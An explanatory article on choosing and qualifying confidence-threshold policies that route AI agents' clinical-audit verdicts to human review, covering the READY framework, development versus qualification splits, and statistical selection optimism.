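# Separate development and qualification data for AI oversight policies

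## What an oversight policy is and what its reliability means

An oversight policy is the complete rule an organisation uses to decide which outputs of an AI system to accept without review and which to send to a human. Organisations need such rules because current systems make too many mistakes to run unattended in work such as medical auditing, but having a person check every output takes much of the time the system should save. Before an organisation relies on a policy, it wants to know how often cases will end correctly under it. It usually has only a limited number of past cases with known answers, and it needs them both to choose the policy and to measure its reliability.

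The usual remedy is to divide the cases into a *development set*, used to choose the policy, and a *qualification set*, used to measure its reliability. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) use these names in *READY or Not*, which describes the READY (Reliable Enterprise Agent Deployment) framework they developed at Scale AI, an AI data and evaluation company. The statistical reasoning behind the division is much older.

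### A clinical audit

READY's worked example is the retrospective audit of hospital records, in which someone reviews a patient's file to establish whether staff followed a protocol or whether a complication occurred. The cases come from *CliniCARE-Bench* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark built on de-identified records from a single academic medical centre. It has 25 audit questions, each applied to 30 patients, for a total of 750 cases.

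One question is whether an intensive-care patient developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours after a CT scan. The AI agent, a system that uses tools to work through a task in several steps, must first determine the patient's baseline level of creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail. It must then find out when the scan took place, rather than when it was ordered, and check every creatinine value from the following 48 hours. A value at least 0.3 mg/dL above the baseline, or at least 1.5 times the baseline, counts as an injury. The agent must handle patients on chronic dialysis separately because these thresholds do not apply to them.

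The agent returns a verdict and states its confidence as a percentage. The verdict is Yes, No, Indeterminate for lack of data, or Indeterminate because the evidence is medically ambiguous. An indeterminate verdict can be the right answer, and it is the only defensible one if nobody measured creatinine in the 48 hours after the scan.

In READY's main analysis, a verdict is correct if it matches the benchmark's reference verdict. The reference verdict is the majority verdict of three AI systems that had the full grading criteria. Clinicians decided the 11 cases in which all three differed. When clinicians checked a sample, they agreed with the reference in 64 of 70 cases, so the reference is good but imperfect. Another organisation could set a stricter standard, for instance by also requiring that the agent took no prohibited shortcut to reach its verdict.

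Once the verdict is in, the hospital can accept it or send the case to a clinician. READY calls this terminal accept-or-escalate oversight. The agent finishes its work before this decision, so the choice of policy doesn't affect what the agent did. A researcher can therefore run each agent once, save the results, and calculate what different policies would have done with them. This doesn't work when a person steps in partway through, because each intervention changes what the agent does next.

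The hospital does not know whether the verdict is right, so it must base its decision on something it can observe, called the *routing signal*. In the audit case, this is the agent's stated confidence. The *routing rule* is the form of the decision: accept the verdict if the signal is at or above a *threshold*, written τ, and otherwise send the case to a clinician. With τ at 85%, the hospital accepts a verdict stated with 90% confidence and sends one stated with 80% to a clinician.

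The signal need not be a true probability, as long as wrong verdicts tend to get lower numbers than right ones. An agent that claims 95% confidence but is right three times in four can still be useful to the hospital if it meets this condition. Even so, the ordering can fail in a particular case. Chatrath, Zhu and Xue (2026), in a post on *CliniCARE-Bench*, describe a patient with cirrhosis who arrived confused and whose abdominal fluid nobody had tested for infection. The defensible verdict was Indeterminate for lack of data. Thirteen of sixteen systems gave a definite verdict, some with confidence as high as 100%, and a threshold on confidence cannot catch an error stated at 100% unless the hospital reviews everything.

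### From threshold to reliability

*Coverage*, c(τ), is the share of cases that the hospital accepts automatically at threshold τ. The remaining share, 1 − c(τ), is the *review burden*. Let a(τ) be the agent's success rate among the accepted cases, and let *review success*, a_h, be the probability that a case sent to a clinician ends correctly. *Deployment reliability*, R(τ), is the share of all cases, accepted or reviewed, that end correctly under the policy.

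The formula for R follows from counting. Out of N cases the hospital accepts c(τ)N, and a fraction a(τ) of these are correct. Clinicians receive the other (1 − c(τ))N, and a fraction a_h of these end correctly. Adding the two counts and dividing by N gives

R(τ) = c(τ)a(τ) + (1 − c(τ))a_h

Take an agent that would get 750 of 1,000 cases right on its own. At some threshold the hospital accepts 600 of its verdicts, of which 510 are correct, so c = 0.60 and a = 0.85. Clinicians take the remaining 400 and resolve 90% of them, which is 360. Altogether 870 cases end correctly:

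R = 0.60 × 0.85 + 0.40 × 0.90 = 0.87

Suppose another agent also gets 750 of 1,000 cases right, but its stated confidence has no relation to whether it is right. If the hospital again accepts 600 verdicts, about 450 of them are correct, and R is 0.45 + 0.36 = 0.81. To reach 0.87 with this agent, the hospital would have to send 800 cases to clinicians instead of 400, which is twice the clinical labour even though the two agents are equally accurate.

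A rearrangement of the formula shows where the difference arises. Write a_0 for the agent's accuracy over all cases and a_r for its accuracy on the cases that go to review. Then

R(τ) − a_0 = (1 − c(τ))(a_h − a_r)

Review adds reliability only to the extent that clinicians do better than the agent would have done on the cases they receive. In the example, the agent with the informative signal would have got 240 of its 400 reviewed cases right, so a_r is 0.60 and review adds 0.40 × 0.30 = 0.12. For the other agent, a_r is 0.75, so its 400 reviews add 0.06.

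Real systems also differ in this way, though less starkly. Chatrath and colleagues report that GPT-5.4, with 72.8% accuracy, needed 39.2% review to qualify at a target of 76%, while Claude Sonnet 5, with 72.5% accuracy, needed 29.6% to qualify at the same target.

Xue, Chatrath and Zhu go further in *Introducing READY*, their announcement of the framework, and write that a benchmark score of 80% reveals almost nothing about whether an agent is ready to deploy. That is a little too strong, because the score sets a floor on R. If the signal is no worse than random and clinicians do at least as well as the agent, R cannot fall below the agent's own accuracy. How far R rises above that floor, and how much review the hospital pays for, depend on the signal, the threshold and the reviewers.

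For this reason, the test evaluates the policy, not the model. The same agent with 75% accuracy yields R = 0.75 if the hospital accepts every answer, 0.87 at the threshold above, and 0.90 if clinicians review every case. The statement "the agent is 87% reliable" is incomplete without the rule for which cases go to whom. The figure also does not carry over to a different model, way of asking for confidence, or team of reviewers, since each of these changes can alter c, a or a_h.

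The formula uses a single number, a_h, for review success, but clinicians may do better on some cases than on others. A hospital that escalates only the least confident verdicts probably gives its clinicians the hardest records, so a_h may drop as τ falls. An organisation can measure a_h by having people review the escalated cases. READY had no such reviews for the audit and assumed a_h = 0.90. The agreement rate of 64 in 70 is close to that figure but does not measure it, because those clinicians were judging from the reports of the three systems behind the reference verdicts, not correcting an agent's doubtful work. READY's reliability figures therefore depend on the assumption that reviewers succeed nine times in ten. Under that assumption, no threshold could raise R above 0.90, because the agents' accepted verdicts were less than 90% reliable at every coverage observed.

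### What a finite sample can show

The hospital cares about the cases it will meet after it adopts the policy. In statistical terms these are the *population*, and R is the probability that a case drawn at random from the population ends correctly. The hospital has a *sample*, a finite number of cases with reference verdicts, so it can only estimate R.

The sample has to come from the right population. For CliniCARE-Bench, Chatrath and colleagues deliberately sampled likely Yes, No and indeterminate cases for each question, and they warn against reading the resulting mix as the frequency of these outcomes in practice. The READY paper describes the mix (47% Yes, 33% No, 20% indeterminate) as the natural distribution of the cohort, which is hard to reconcile with that warning. The mix matters because some cases are harder for agents than others. Pooled over the sixteen systems, verdicts of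 Yes were correct 86% of the time and verdicts of medical ambiguity only 34% of the time. A hospital with more ambiguous records should expect a different R from the same policy, and a larger sample of the benchmark's cases would not remove that difference.

Even when a sample comes from the right population, a point estimate above the *target*, Y, is weak evidence that R is above Y, because the estimate varies by chance. Suppose the hospital's target is 0.85. It tests a policy on 100 cases, with real clinicians handling the escalated ones, and 87 end correctly. A policy with a true reliability of 0.84, which is below the target, would score 85 or more in nearly half of all samples of that size.

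A *lower confidence bound* takes the luck into account. The analyst calculates it from the sample by a method that gives a result at or below the true reliability in at least 95% of samples. Both 87 correct cases out of 100 and 870 out of 1,000 give an estimate of 0.87. The usual bound is about 0.80 for the smaller sample, well short of the target, and just over 0.85 for the larger one, so only the larger sample supports the claim.

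In READY, a policy *qualifies* only if its lower bound is at least Y. If a policy's true reliability is below Y, the bound can reach Y only by exceeding the true value. That happens in at most 5% of samples, so the hospital has at most a 5% chance of passing such a policy. In exchange, it will sometimes turn away a good policy because the sample was too small to show that its reliability is at least Y, so READY allows the result "insufficient evidence" as well as "not qualified".

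The 95% holds only if the hospital chose the policy without using the cases from which it calculates the bound. If it tried fifty thresholds on those cases and kept the one with the best score, some of that score is luck that will not carry over to new patients.

### Choose, freeze, test

To meet this condition, the organisation uses the development set to make every choice that determines the policy. READY lists these choices as the routing rule, the threshold, the procedure that searches for the threshold, and any *margin*, δ, by which a policy must exceed Y on the development cases to be selected. The organisation then *freezes* the policy, which means fixing every part of it before anyone sees a qualification outcome. It then runs the frozen policy on the qualification set and compares the lower bound with Y. If the policy fails, the organisation may change it, but it needs new cases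 to test the changed version.

For the audit, Chatrath and colleagues randomly split the 750 cases once, into 375 for development and 375 for qualification, and used the same split for all sixteen systems.

Readers who know machine learning will recognise the pattern. Its practitioners usually keep three sets of data apart:

| Set in machine learning | What practitioners do with it | Counterpart for an oversight policy |
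|---|---|---|
| Training set | Fit the model's parameters | No separate set; analysts fit the threshold on the development set |
| Validation set | Choose between models and settings | Development set |
| Test set | Estimate the finished model's performance | Qualification set |

The development set thus serves as both training and validation data, but there is much less to fit because the agent is already trained. A single number, τ, may be all that is left. The qualification set is much like a test set, except that people often report test scores for comparison, whereas qualification results are used to decide whether the policy meets a target fixed in advance.

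"Validation" means different things in READY and in machine learning. Xue and colleagues call the final phase of READY "independent validation", meaning the test on qualification cases. In machine learning, people consult the validation set repeatedly while choosing among candidates, so its cases belong on the development side. Many practitioners call it the "dev set", which fits READY's usage well enough.

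## Choosing the policy on development cases

To choose the audit threshold, the hospital needs to know the agent's stated confidence in each development case and whether its verdict was correct.

### Scanning the thresholds

The hospital runs the agent once on every development case, without review, and records the signal and the outcome. Every case needs a signal, even when the agent fails to give one. Among the 12,000 runs behind READY's results, seven reports stated no confidence and one run produced no report. Chatrath and colleagues gave these eight runs a signal of zero, so any threshold above zero sends them to a clinician.

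The analyst then sorts the cases by signal. Cases with the same signal form a group that no threshold can split, so the candidate thresholds are the distinct values that occur in the data, plus the option of reviewing everything. Suppose the hospital has 400 development cases, the agent states only five different confidence values, and review success is 0.90:

| Threshold τ | Verdicts accepted | Correct among them | Review burden | Estimated R |
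|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review everything | 0 | 0 | 100% | 0.900 |
| 95% | 100 | 88 | 75% | 0.895 |
| 90% | 200 | 170 | 50% | 0.875 |
| 85% | 280 | 230 | 30% | 0.845 |
| 75% | 340 | 266 | 15% | 0.800 |
| 60% | 400 | 296 | 0% | 0.740 |

At τ = 85%, for instance, the hospital accepts 280 verdicts, of which 230 are correct, and clinicians correctly resolve 108 of the other 120 cases. That makes 338 of 400 cases correct, an accuracy of 0.845.

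READY used a target Y of 0.76 and a margin δ of 0.05 for its main comparison. With these values, a threshold must reach 0.81 on the development cases. The thresholds in the last two rows fail. Of those that pass, τ = 85% requires the least review, so the hospital selects it. Without the margin, it would have selected τ = 75% and halved the clinicians' work. The margin is needed because the development estimate for the selected threshold tends to be too high.

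Lowering the threshold by one step adds one group to the accepted cases. If the group has n cases and the agent got k of them right, the estimate of R changes by (k − a_h n)/N, where N is the number of development cases. The estimate falls whenever the agent does worse on a group than clinicians would. In the group at 75%, the agent got 36 of 60 cases right and clinicians would have gotten 54 right, so accepting the group means 18 fewer correct cases and lowers the estimate by 0.045.

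In a small sample, the AI can do better than clinicians on a group of eight cases by luck. The estimate may then fall below the required value at one threshold and rise back above it at a lower one. An analyst who works down the thresholds and stops at the first failure will choose a different threshold from one who checks them all. Either method is defensible, so the hospital should choose one before looking at the results.

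It should also specify where to set the threshold between two observed values. Any τ above 75% and up to 85% gives the same decisions on these 400 cases. But if the agent later states 80% for a new patient, a threshold of 78% accepts the verdict and a threshold of 85% does not. The higher threshold is more cautious, because the development cases contain no evidence about verdicts stated at 80%.

### Why least cost means least review

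READY poses the choice as an optimisation problem. Write R_dev(τ) for the development estimate of reliability and C(τ) for the expected cost per case. The hospital should

minimise C(τ) subject to R_dev(τ) ≥ Y + δ

If each agent run costs k_m and each review costs k_h, then

C(τ) = k_m + k_h(1 − c(τ))

The hospital runs the agent on every case, so it pays k_m per case at every threshold. Only the review cost depends on τ, and it is proportional to the review burden. If a run costs $2 and a review costs $40, the policy at 85% costs $14 per case and the policy at 90% costs $22.

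When a policy uses a single threshold, the lowest threshold that meets the constraint also requires the least review work, even if some cases take longer to review than others. A higher threshold sends to review every case that a lower one does, plus some more, so it adds work as long as the work of reviewing a given case doesn't depend on the policy. The assumption that all reviews take equal work matters when the hospital compares two signals or two kinds of rule, because they may select different cases. For example, reviewing 30% of cases at 40 minutes each takes an average of 12 minutes per case overall, while reviewing 35% at 30 minutes each takes 10.5. For such comparisons, READY estimates the review work from the individual cases.

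*Act or Escalate?* (2026) bases the threshold on the costs of reviews and errors instead of a reliability target. If a review costs c_r and a wrong automatic decision costs c_w, an agent with probability p of being right should act when its expected loss, (1 − p)c_w, is below c_r. The best threshold on p is therefore 1 − c_r/c_w, which is 0.90 when a review costs $40 and an error costs $400.

This needs no search over thresholds, but unlike the scan, it needs a signal that is a true probability. If an agent claims a 95% chance of being right but is right only 75% of the time, the hospital would accept an expected loss of $100 to save $40. With a reliability target, the hospital also doesn't have to set a cost for a missed kidney injury, although the target implies one. Choosing 85% over 75% in the example means doing 60 more reviews to prevent 18 errors, or a little over three reviews per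 error.

### What belongs to the policy

The organisation has more to fix on development data than the threshold and the margin:

| Choice | What to fix | If it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Success criterion | What counts as a correct case | Re-score the saved runs, if the logs hold what the new criterion needs |
| Signal definition | Which score, on what scale, and its value when missing | Recompute, or rerun the agent if the logs lack the new signal |
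| Rule family | One threshold, a rule by verdict, or a learned rule | Recompute from saved runs |
| Threshold | The exact value of τ | Recompute from saved runs |
| Optimisation procedure | Which candidates to check, and in what order | Recompute from saved runs |
| Margin | The value of δ | Recompute from saved runs |
| Prompts | Task instructions and the wording that asks for confidence | Rerun the agent |
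| Model version | The exact model, its tools and the software around it | Rerun the agent |

The success criterion affects how many cases need review, which is easy to overlook because it seems to concern only grading. Chatrath and colleagues repeated their analysis with a stricter criterion, under which a correct verdict didn't count if the agent had made a disqualifying process error in reaching it. Such errors occurred in 21.9% of runs. Across all targets and systems, the average review burden rose from 53.0% to 69.8%. At a target of 0.76, the burden for two Gemini Flash models rose from about 38% to 100%.

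The hospital also needs to fix the target and the assumed review success because, although they are not part of the policy, they affect which policy is selected. For Claude Sonnet 5 at a target of 0.76, the selected policy reviewed 41.6% of cases if clinicians were assumed to succeed 80% of the time and 25.6% if the assumed rate was 95%. READY stores these assumptions separately from the run records, so another organisation can put in its own values and select a policy again.

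READY records exact identifiers for the model and its environment, such as the code version, software image and random seeds. A model's name is not enough, because if the provider updates the model without changing its name, the hospital has a different policy even if the threshold stays the same.

### Signals with few distinct values

The scan can only choose among the thresholds the signal provides. Over the 750 audit cases, GPT-5.4-mini's stated confidence took 36 different values, and Gemini-3.1-Pro's took only 5. The Gemini models output 100% confidence on up to 73% of cases. When a model does this on most cases, even the strictest threshold accepts most verdicts, and the only stricter option is to review everything.

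The selected policies reflect this difference. At targets of 0.71, 0.76 and 0.80, GPT-5.4-mini needed 29.1%, 49.1% and 67.2% review. Gemini-3.1-Pro needed 33.6% at the lowest target and 100% at the other two. Gemini-3.1-Pro was more accurate on the development cases, at 70.9% against 67.5%, but at 0.76 only GPT-5.4-mini reduced the clinicians' work.

A coarse confidence signal can also make a hospital exceed its reliability target by sending more cases to review than necessary. Qwen-3.7-Plus and MiniMax-M3 were both 66.4% accurate on the development cases, but Qwen's confidence was the better guide to its mistakes: a randomly chosen correct verdict had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one 71% of the time for Qwen and 68% for MiniMax, counting ties as half. Yet at a target of 0.76, the selected policy sent 61.9% of cases to review for Qwen and 33.9% for MiniMax.

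Chatrath and colleagues attribute this to overshoot. The nearest threshold that met the constraint for Qwen gave a reliability of 0.874 on the qualification cases, 11 points above the target. The problem was how the cases were spread over the stated confidence values, since the two models stated similar numbers of distinct values on those cases (18 for Qwen and 19 for MiniMax). In READY's published results, Qwen's review burden goes from 31.5% to 61.9% with nothing in between, which suggests that about 30% of its cases share one stated confidence. At a target of 0.80, the same Qwen policy still met the constraint, while MiniMax needed 61.1% review, so the gap between them almost disappeared. A comparison of two systems at one target can therefore depend mostly on where their thresholds happen to fall. Chatrath and colleagues recommend comparing systems over a range of targets.

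The simplest remedy is to accept a random subset of a tied group. In the table above, τ = 85% gives 0.845 with 30% review, and τ = 75% gives 0.800 with 15%. If the hospital accepts 46 of the 60 verdicts with 75% stated confidence, chosen at random, it can expect 0.81 with 18.5% review. Some hospitals will not want to choose at random which of two patients with the same stated confidence gets a review. READY considers only thresholds at the boundaries between groups.

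A confidence score with more distinct values gives more thresholds to choose from. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026) compares two ways of reading a stated confidence from the model Qwen3-32B on four classification datasets. Using the stated number directly gave at most 12 distinct values. In one case, reaching 98% accuracy meant going from rejecting 23.6% of predictions to rejecting 39.7%, because no threshold lay in between. The second method computes the expected confidence from the probabilities that the model assigns to each possible digit, which gave at least 630 distinct values.

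*The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification* (2026) likewise finds that stated confidence ranks cases well but is too coarse for fine control. Asking the model several times and combining the answers gave the finest scores, but it multiplied the cost and sometimes made strong models worse. Both papers study classification, so their results may not carry over to an agent that searches a patient's record for many steps before stating its confidence. Finer scores also offer more thresholds to choose from, which makes it more likely that the chosen one did well by luck.

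### One threshold or a more elaborate rule

A single confidence threshold ignores everything else the hospital knows about a case, including the agent's verdict. In READY's data, agents were right far more often when they answered Yes than when they called a case medically ambiguous, but their average stated confidence was only nine points higher (89% versus 80%).

Chatrath and colleagues compared the single threshold with a rule that sends every indeterminate verdict to review and applies a threshold only to Yes and No verdicts. Averaged over 496 policies (sixteen systems at 31 targets each), the rule needed less review than the single threshold, 48.9% against 53.0%. They had expected it to waste clinicians' time, since an indeterminate verdict can be correct. It reduced review because indeterminate verdicts were correct only 49% of the time, compared with 76% for Yes and No verdicts.

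They also argue that a rule that ignores the verdict discards nothing useful, because confidence still separates right from wrong answers within each type of verdict. That shows that confidence adds something to the verdict, but not that the verdict adds nothing to confidence. The lower review burden suggests that the verdict does add something, and they concede that a policy using both would do better than one using either alone.

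Their remaining objections to the rule are reasonable. It can never accept an indeterminate verdict, however confident, so it cannot reduce review below a certain amount. It also works only as long as indeterminate verdicts stay unreliable. Since the comparison comes from the qualification half, a hospital that changed its rule because of that comparison would be using qualification cases for development.

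A separate threshold for each verdict would use both kinds of information, but the hospital would have to estimate four numbers from the same cases. In READY's development half, only 13 cases had medical ambiguity as the reference verdict. Two or three lucky answers among those 13 could move the threshold for that verdict a long way.

A learned rule goes further and decides case by case from many features. Whether that pays is the subject of a study by Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Regime Theory of Controller Class Selection for LLM Action Decisions*. Their systems did not choose between acceptance and human review. For each question they could answer directly, gather context first, pass the question to a larger model, or abstain. The choice of rule family is the same kind of problem, though. Jiang and colleagues compared three families:

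- a fixed action for every case
- a grouped rule, which sorts cases into four to eight clusters and picks one action for each cluster
- a per-case rule, which a learning algorithm fits to the features of individual cases

They scored the families by nested cross-validation. They divided each dataset into five parts, held one out, and used the other four both to choose among the versions of a rule and to fit it. Within those four parts they made the choice by a second, inner round of cross-validation, so the held-out part played no role in it. They then scored the fitted rule once on the held-out part, repeated this for all five parts, and ran the whole procedure with five random seeds. The score is a loss, which counts wrong answers, unsupported claims and a small charge for computation, so lower is better:

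| Dataset | Cases | Fixed action | Grouped rule | Per-case rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FOLIO (logic problems) | 203 | 0.7520 | **0.7195** | 0.7546 |
| HallusionBench (misleading images) | 920 | 1.0000 | 0.9093 | **0.8970** |
| SMS-Spam (text messages) | 1,114 | **0.0590** | 0.0590 | 0.0591 |
| A-OKVQA (questions about images) | 1,145 | 0.4138 | 0.3902 | **0.3805** |

On the smallest dataset the grouped rule won, and the per-case rule did slightly worse than no rule at all. On two of the larger datasets the per-case rule won. SMS-Spam breaks the pattern. It has almost as many cases as A-OKVQA, but the direct answer was already 99% accurate, and a different action would have helped in only 0.9% of cases. (On that dataset the grouped rule simply reproduced the fixed action.)

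Jiang and colleagues also derive how many cases are enough to tell whether a per-case rule helps or hurts:

n_min = 2α(1 − α) ln(2/ε) / (qβ²)

Here α measures how well the rule's score ranks right answers above wrong ones, q is the share of cases the rule diverts from a direct answer, and ε is the accepted chance of getting the comparison backwards. The margin β is how far α is above the level where diverting cases becomes worthwhile. Because β is squared in the formula, halving the margin quadruples the number of cases needed.

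With ε at 0.05 and q at 0.3, the formula gives 23 cases for HallusionBench, 45 for A-OKVQA and 1,898 for FOLIO, which has only 203 cases. The difference between FOLIO and HallusionBench comes almost entirely from β, which is 0.053 for FOLIO and 0.469 for HallusionBench. Their values of α are close, at 0.69 and 0.72. So the table doesn't show that the best family depends on sample size alone, because the four datasets also differ in how much a per-case signal can gain.

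Jiang and colleagues varied the number of cases independently only in experiments on artificial data. In one, they varied it from 150 to 4,800 and also varied the strength of the per-case signal. The grouped rule did better at every size from 300 up when the signal was weakest, while the per-case rule did better at every size with each of the four strongest signals.

The grouped rule's advantage of 0.0325 on FOLIO adds up to about 6.6 units of loss over the 203 cases, and a single wrong answer adds about 1.5, so a new sample of the same size might reverse the order. Jiang and colleagues also calculated α and β from the held-out results, so the formula's agreement with the winners is more an explanation of the results than a prediction.

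The FOLIO results show the risk of fitting flexible rules to small samples. When Jiang and colleagues formed the groups with a decision tree instead of clustering, the loss rose to 0.7981, well above that of the fixed action. Choosing the rule family automatically by inner cross-validation didn't help much either. It picked a grouped rule in 19 of 25 rounds, a per-case rule in 4 and a fixed action in 2, and the average gain over answering directly shrank from 0.033 to 0.003.

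A hospital with 375 development cases has good reason to start with a single threshold. It should adopt a more elaborate rule only if that rule clearly outperforms the threshold in cross-validation within the development set.

If the signal comes from a trained model, the hospital needs cross-validation even to set one threshold, because a model tends to look more accurate on the cases it was trained on. *LEASH* (2026), a system that decides when a computer-using agent should escalate, uses ten-fold cross-validation on a separate set of reference tasks. Each task is scored by a model fitted to the other nine folds, and the thresholds are quantiles of those scores. The developers then refit the model on all the reference tasks and keep the same thresholds. The remaining weakness is that the final model differs slightly from the ten that produced the scores.

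### When saved runs are enough

Review in the audit comes after the agent has finished, so the hospital can replay its saved runs under any threshold. Chatrath and colleagues selected all 496 policies from one set of 12,000 runs and repeated the selection for five assumed values of review success, without rerunning an agent. Replay also makes thresholds easier to compare, because each one is applied to the same verdicts.

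This works only if review leaves the agent's work unchanged. If the hospital stored clinicians' corrections in a memory that the agent consulted on later patients, the threshold would affect later verdicts, and the saved runs would no longer show what would happen under a different threshold.

The problem is more direct when people step in during the work. Suppose a clinician checks the patient's baseline creatinine whenever the agent is unsure of it, and the agent continues with the corrected value. The correction may change the rest of the run, including the verdict and the confidence. A saved run without the correction doesn't show these changes, so the hospital has to rerun the agent under each candidate policy, with a real or simulated clinician taking part. Ten candidates on 375 cases means 3,750 runs instead of 375. Each candidate's results also have their own random variation, because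 the same agent can behave differently on the same case. READY's framework covers such policies, but its published results do not.

*ReDAct* (2026) shows what can go wrong when developers use saved runs anyway. In this system, a small model works through a task and passes the steps it is unsure of to a larger, more expensive one. To set the threshold, the developers run the small model alone and choose, from the uncertainty scores they observe, the one that would have led to the intended number of calls to the larger model per task. But once the larger model takes over some steps, the small model reaches situations it would not have reached alone and its uncertainty scores shift, so the number of calls may miss the intended figure. The same concern applies to *LEASH*, whose developers collected the reference runs with escalation switched off.

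*ReDAct* proposes a warm-up period with the larger model switched on, during which the developers adjust the threshold until the average number of calls is right. The warm-up tasks help set the threshold, so they belong to the development set.

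## Why a policy scores too well on the cases that selected it

When a hospital chooses a threshold on its development cases, the chosen policy's score on those cases is on average higher than the policy's true reliability. The excess is the policy's *selection optimism*. It arises even if the cases come from the right population, the reference verdicts are correct and the analysis contains no mistakes.

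### Reliability plus luck

Let R_j be the true reliability of candidate policy j, and R̂_j its score on the development set. Then

R̂_j = R_j + e_j

where e_j is the sampling error, the part of the score that comes from which patients happened to be in the sample. For a policy that the hospital fixed in advance, e_j averages zero over repeated samples. Its typical size, for a policy that accepts every verdict, is σ = √(R(1 − R)/N). With an agent that is right 75% of the time and 375 cases, σ is 0.022, so the score lands between 0.73 and 0.77 in about two samples out of three.

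Now suppose the hospital scores several candidates and keeps the one with the highest score. A candidate can score highest because R_j is high or because e_j is high, and the hospital cannot tell which. Candidates with positive errors are more likely to win, so the winner's error averages above zero.

The proof takes two steps. Let J be the winner in a given sample and b the candidate with the highest true reliability. The winner's score is at least as high as b's score in every sample, because it is the highest score. Which candidate is b doesn't depend on the sample, so b's score averages exactly R_b. And the winner's true reliability can never exceed R_b. Therefore

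E[R̂_J] ≥ R_b ≥ E[R_J]

The gap between the two ends is the selection optimism. It disappears only when one candidate is so much better than the rest that it wins in practically every sample. The argument holds for any sample size, whether or not the candidates are independent, but it covers only the quantity the hospital maximised. The winning policy's other figures, such as its accuracy on a single type of verdict, may be too high or too low.

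The hospital can still pick the policy that scored best. If ten candidates are equally reliable, it loses nothing by doing so. Its mistake would be to quote the winning score as the reliability that patients will get.

### Many candidates and many thresholds

For k candidates that are equally good and whose errors are independent, the size of the optimism is easy to write down:

E[R̂_J] − R ≈ σ m_k

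Here m_k is the expected largest value among k draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 0.56 for two draws, 1.54 for ten and 2.25 for fifty, and it always stays below √(2 ln k), which grows very slowly. For agents that are right 75% of the time, the expected excess in percentage points is:

| Development cases | σ | Best of 2 | Best of 10 | Best of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.3 | 2.4 | 6.7 | 9.7 |
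| 375 | 2.2 | 1.3 | 3.4 | 5.0 |
| 1,500 | 1.1 | 0.6 | 1.7 | 2.5 |
| 6,000 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 1.3 |

Quadrupling the number of cases halves the excess in the selected policy's score. Increasing the number of candidate policies from ten to fifty raises that excess by a little less than half.

Real candidates are rarely independent, because the hospital scores them all on the same patients, and a record that causes a mistake under one prompt often causes one under another. If the errors in every two candidates' scores have correlation ρ, the expected excess is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). With ρ = 0.5, the best of ten prompts on 375 cases scores about 2.4 points too high instead of 3.4.

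Policies with neighbouring thresholds are an extreme example of this, because they differ only on cases whose signal lies between the thresholds. If eight cases lie between two thresholds and the agent gets 75% of such cases right, the sampling error in the difference between the two scores is only about 0.3 points, compared with 2.2 for the score of a fully automated policy. Luck in the other 367 cases raises or lowers both scores by the same amount.

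An analyst can calculate how much a whole scan of thresholds inflates the score. Suppose every case has a different confidence value, confidence is unrelated to whether the verdict is right, and clinicians and the agent both succeed 75% of the time. Every threshold then has the same true reliability, 0.75, so scores differ only by chance. When a_h is an assumed constant, reviewed cases add no sampling error, so the error starts at zero when clinicians review everything and builds up as coverage grows. As the analyst lowers the threshold one case at a time, the score rises slightly with each correct verdict and falls with each wrong one. This is a random walk, and the expected highest point of a long random walk is √(2/π), or about 0.8, times the standard deviation of its endpoint. On 375 cases that comes to about 1.7 points, so a scan of 376 candidate thresholds produces less optimism than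 a choice among three independent policies.

The excess grows when the rule has more parts to fit. Suppose the agent's verdicts fall equally into four types and the hospital sets a separate threshold for each. The hospital then picks the highest point of each of four shorter walks, which raises the expected excess to about 3.3 points. With d thresholds on d equal groups, the excess is roughly √d times the excess from a single threshold.

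### The cheapest policy that just passes

READY's selection rule picks the policy with the least review among those whose score reaches the required value, rather than the policy with the highest score, so the selected policy's score is usually only slightly above that value. Luck can still inflate a score that close to the required value, because a low-review policy that truly falls short of the target can be selected only when the error in its score is positive and large enough to cover the shortfall.

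A worked example shows how often this happens. Suppose the agent is right 75% of the time and its stated confidence is pure noise. Clinicians succeed on 90% of the cases they receive, the target Y is 0.76, and the hospital has 375 development cases and uses no margin. Because confidence is noise, any threshold accepts what is in effect a random subset of cases, and

R = 0.75c + 0.90(1 − c) = 0.90 − 0.15c

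This equals 0.76 at c = 0.933. To truly meet the target, a policy must therefore send at least one case in fifteen to a clinician, or 25 out of 375. Full automation has a true reliability of 0.75 and misses the target.

The hospital doesn't know the 0.75. It sees X, the number of correct verdicts among the 375, and full automation looks acceptable if X is at least 0.76 × 375 = 285. The expected value of X is 281.25 and its standard deviation is 8.4, so the agent needs to do better than expected by fewer than four cases. The exact chance is a binomial sum:

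P(X ≥ 285) = Σ C(375, x) 0.75^x 0.25^(375 − x), for x from 285 to 375, ≈ 0.35

Full automation requires no review, so the selection rule chooses it whenever its sample score meets the target. This happens in about 35% of samples, and the hospital then adopts a policy that misses the target. The average score in those samples is about 0.773, so the policy appears to be 1.3 percentage points above the target when it is actually 1 point below. Over the next 10,000 patients, the hospital should expect about 7,500 cases to end correctly instead of the 7,600 it requires.

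The 35% includes only full automation. If the signal takes many distinct values, the hospital can also select a policy with, say, 2% review, which fails too. At c = 0.933, true reliability equals the target, and the estimate exceeds the target in about half of all samples. When it does, the search continues to a lower threshold, where true reliability is below 0.76. Altogether, about half of samples lead to a policy that fails.

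The figure of one half also holds roughly when the signal is informative. The true reliability curve still crosses Y at some threshold, and the search stops close to where the estimated curve crosses it. If the thresholds lie close together, the estimate at that point is too high about as often as it is too low. An estimate that is too low leads to some unnecessary reviews, while one that is too high gives the hospital a policy below its target, and the development score looks the same either way. A coarse signal can protect the hospital by accident, because the next available threshold may overshoot the target by a wide margin, as it did for Qwen-3.7-Plus, but the hospital then reviews more cases than necessary.

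The same mechanism explains an odd result in READY. When Chatrath and colleagues raised the assumed success of clinician review from 0.85 to 1.00, the number of policies that qualified fell from 472 to 463 out of 496, even though more successful clinicians can only raise the reliability of a fixed policy that uses them. The higher assumption made the development requirement easier to meet, so the search lowered thresholds until the estimates were again only just high enough, and average review fell from 65.1% to 38.9%. GPT-5.6-Luna qualified at a target of 0.76 with an assumed review success of 0.80 and of 0.90, but not with 0.85. Under the stricter success criterion, which counts process errors as failures, the search had to choose much more cautious thresholds, and 488 policies qualified instead of 469.

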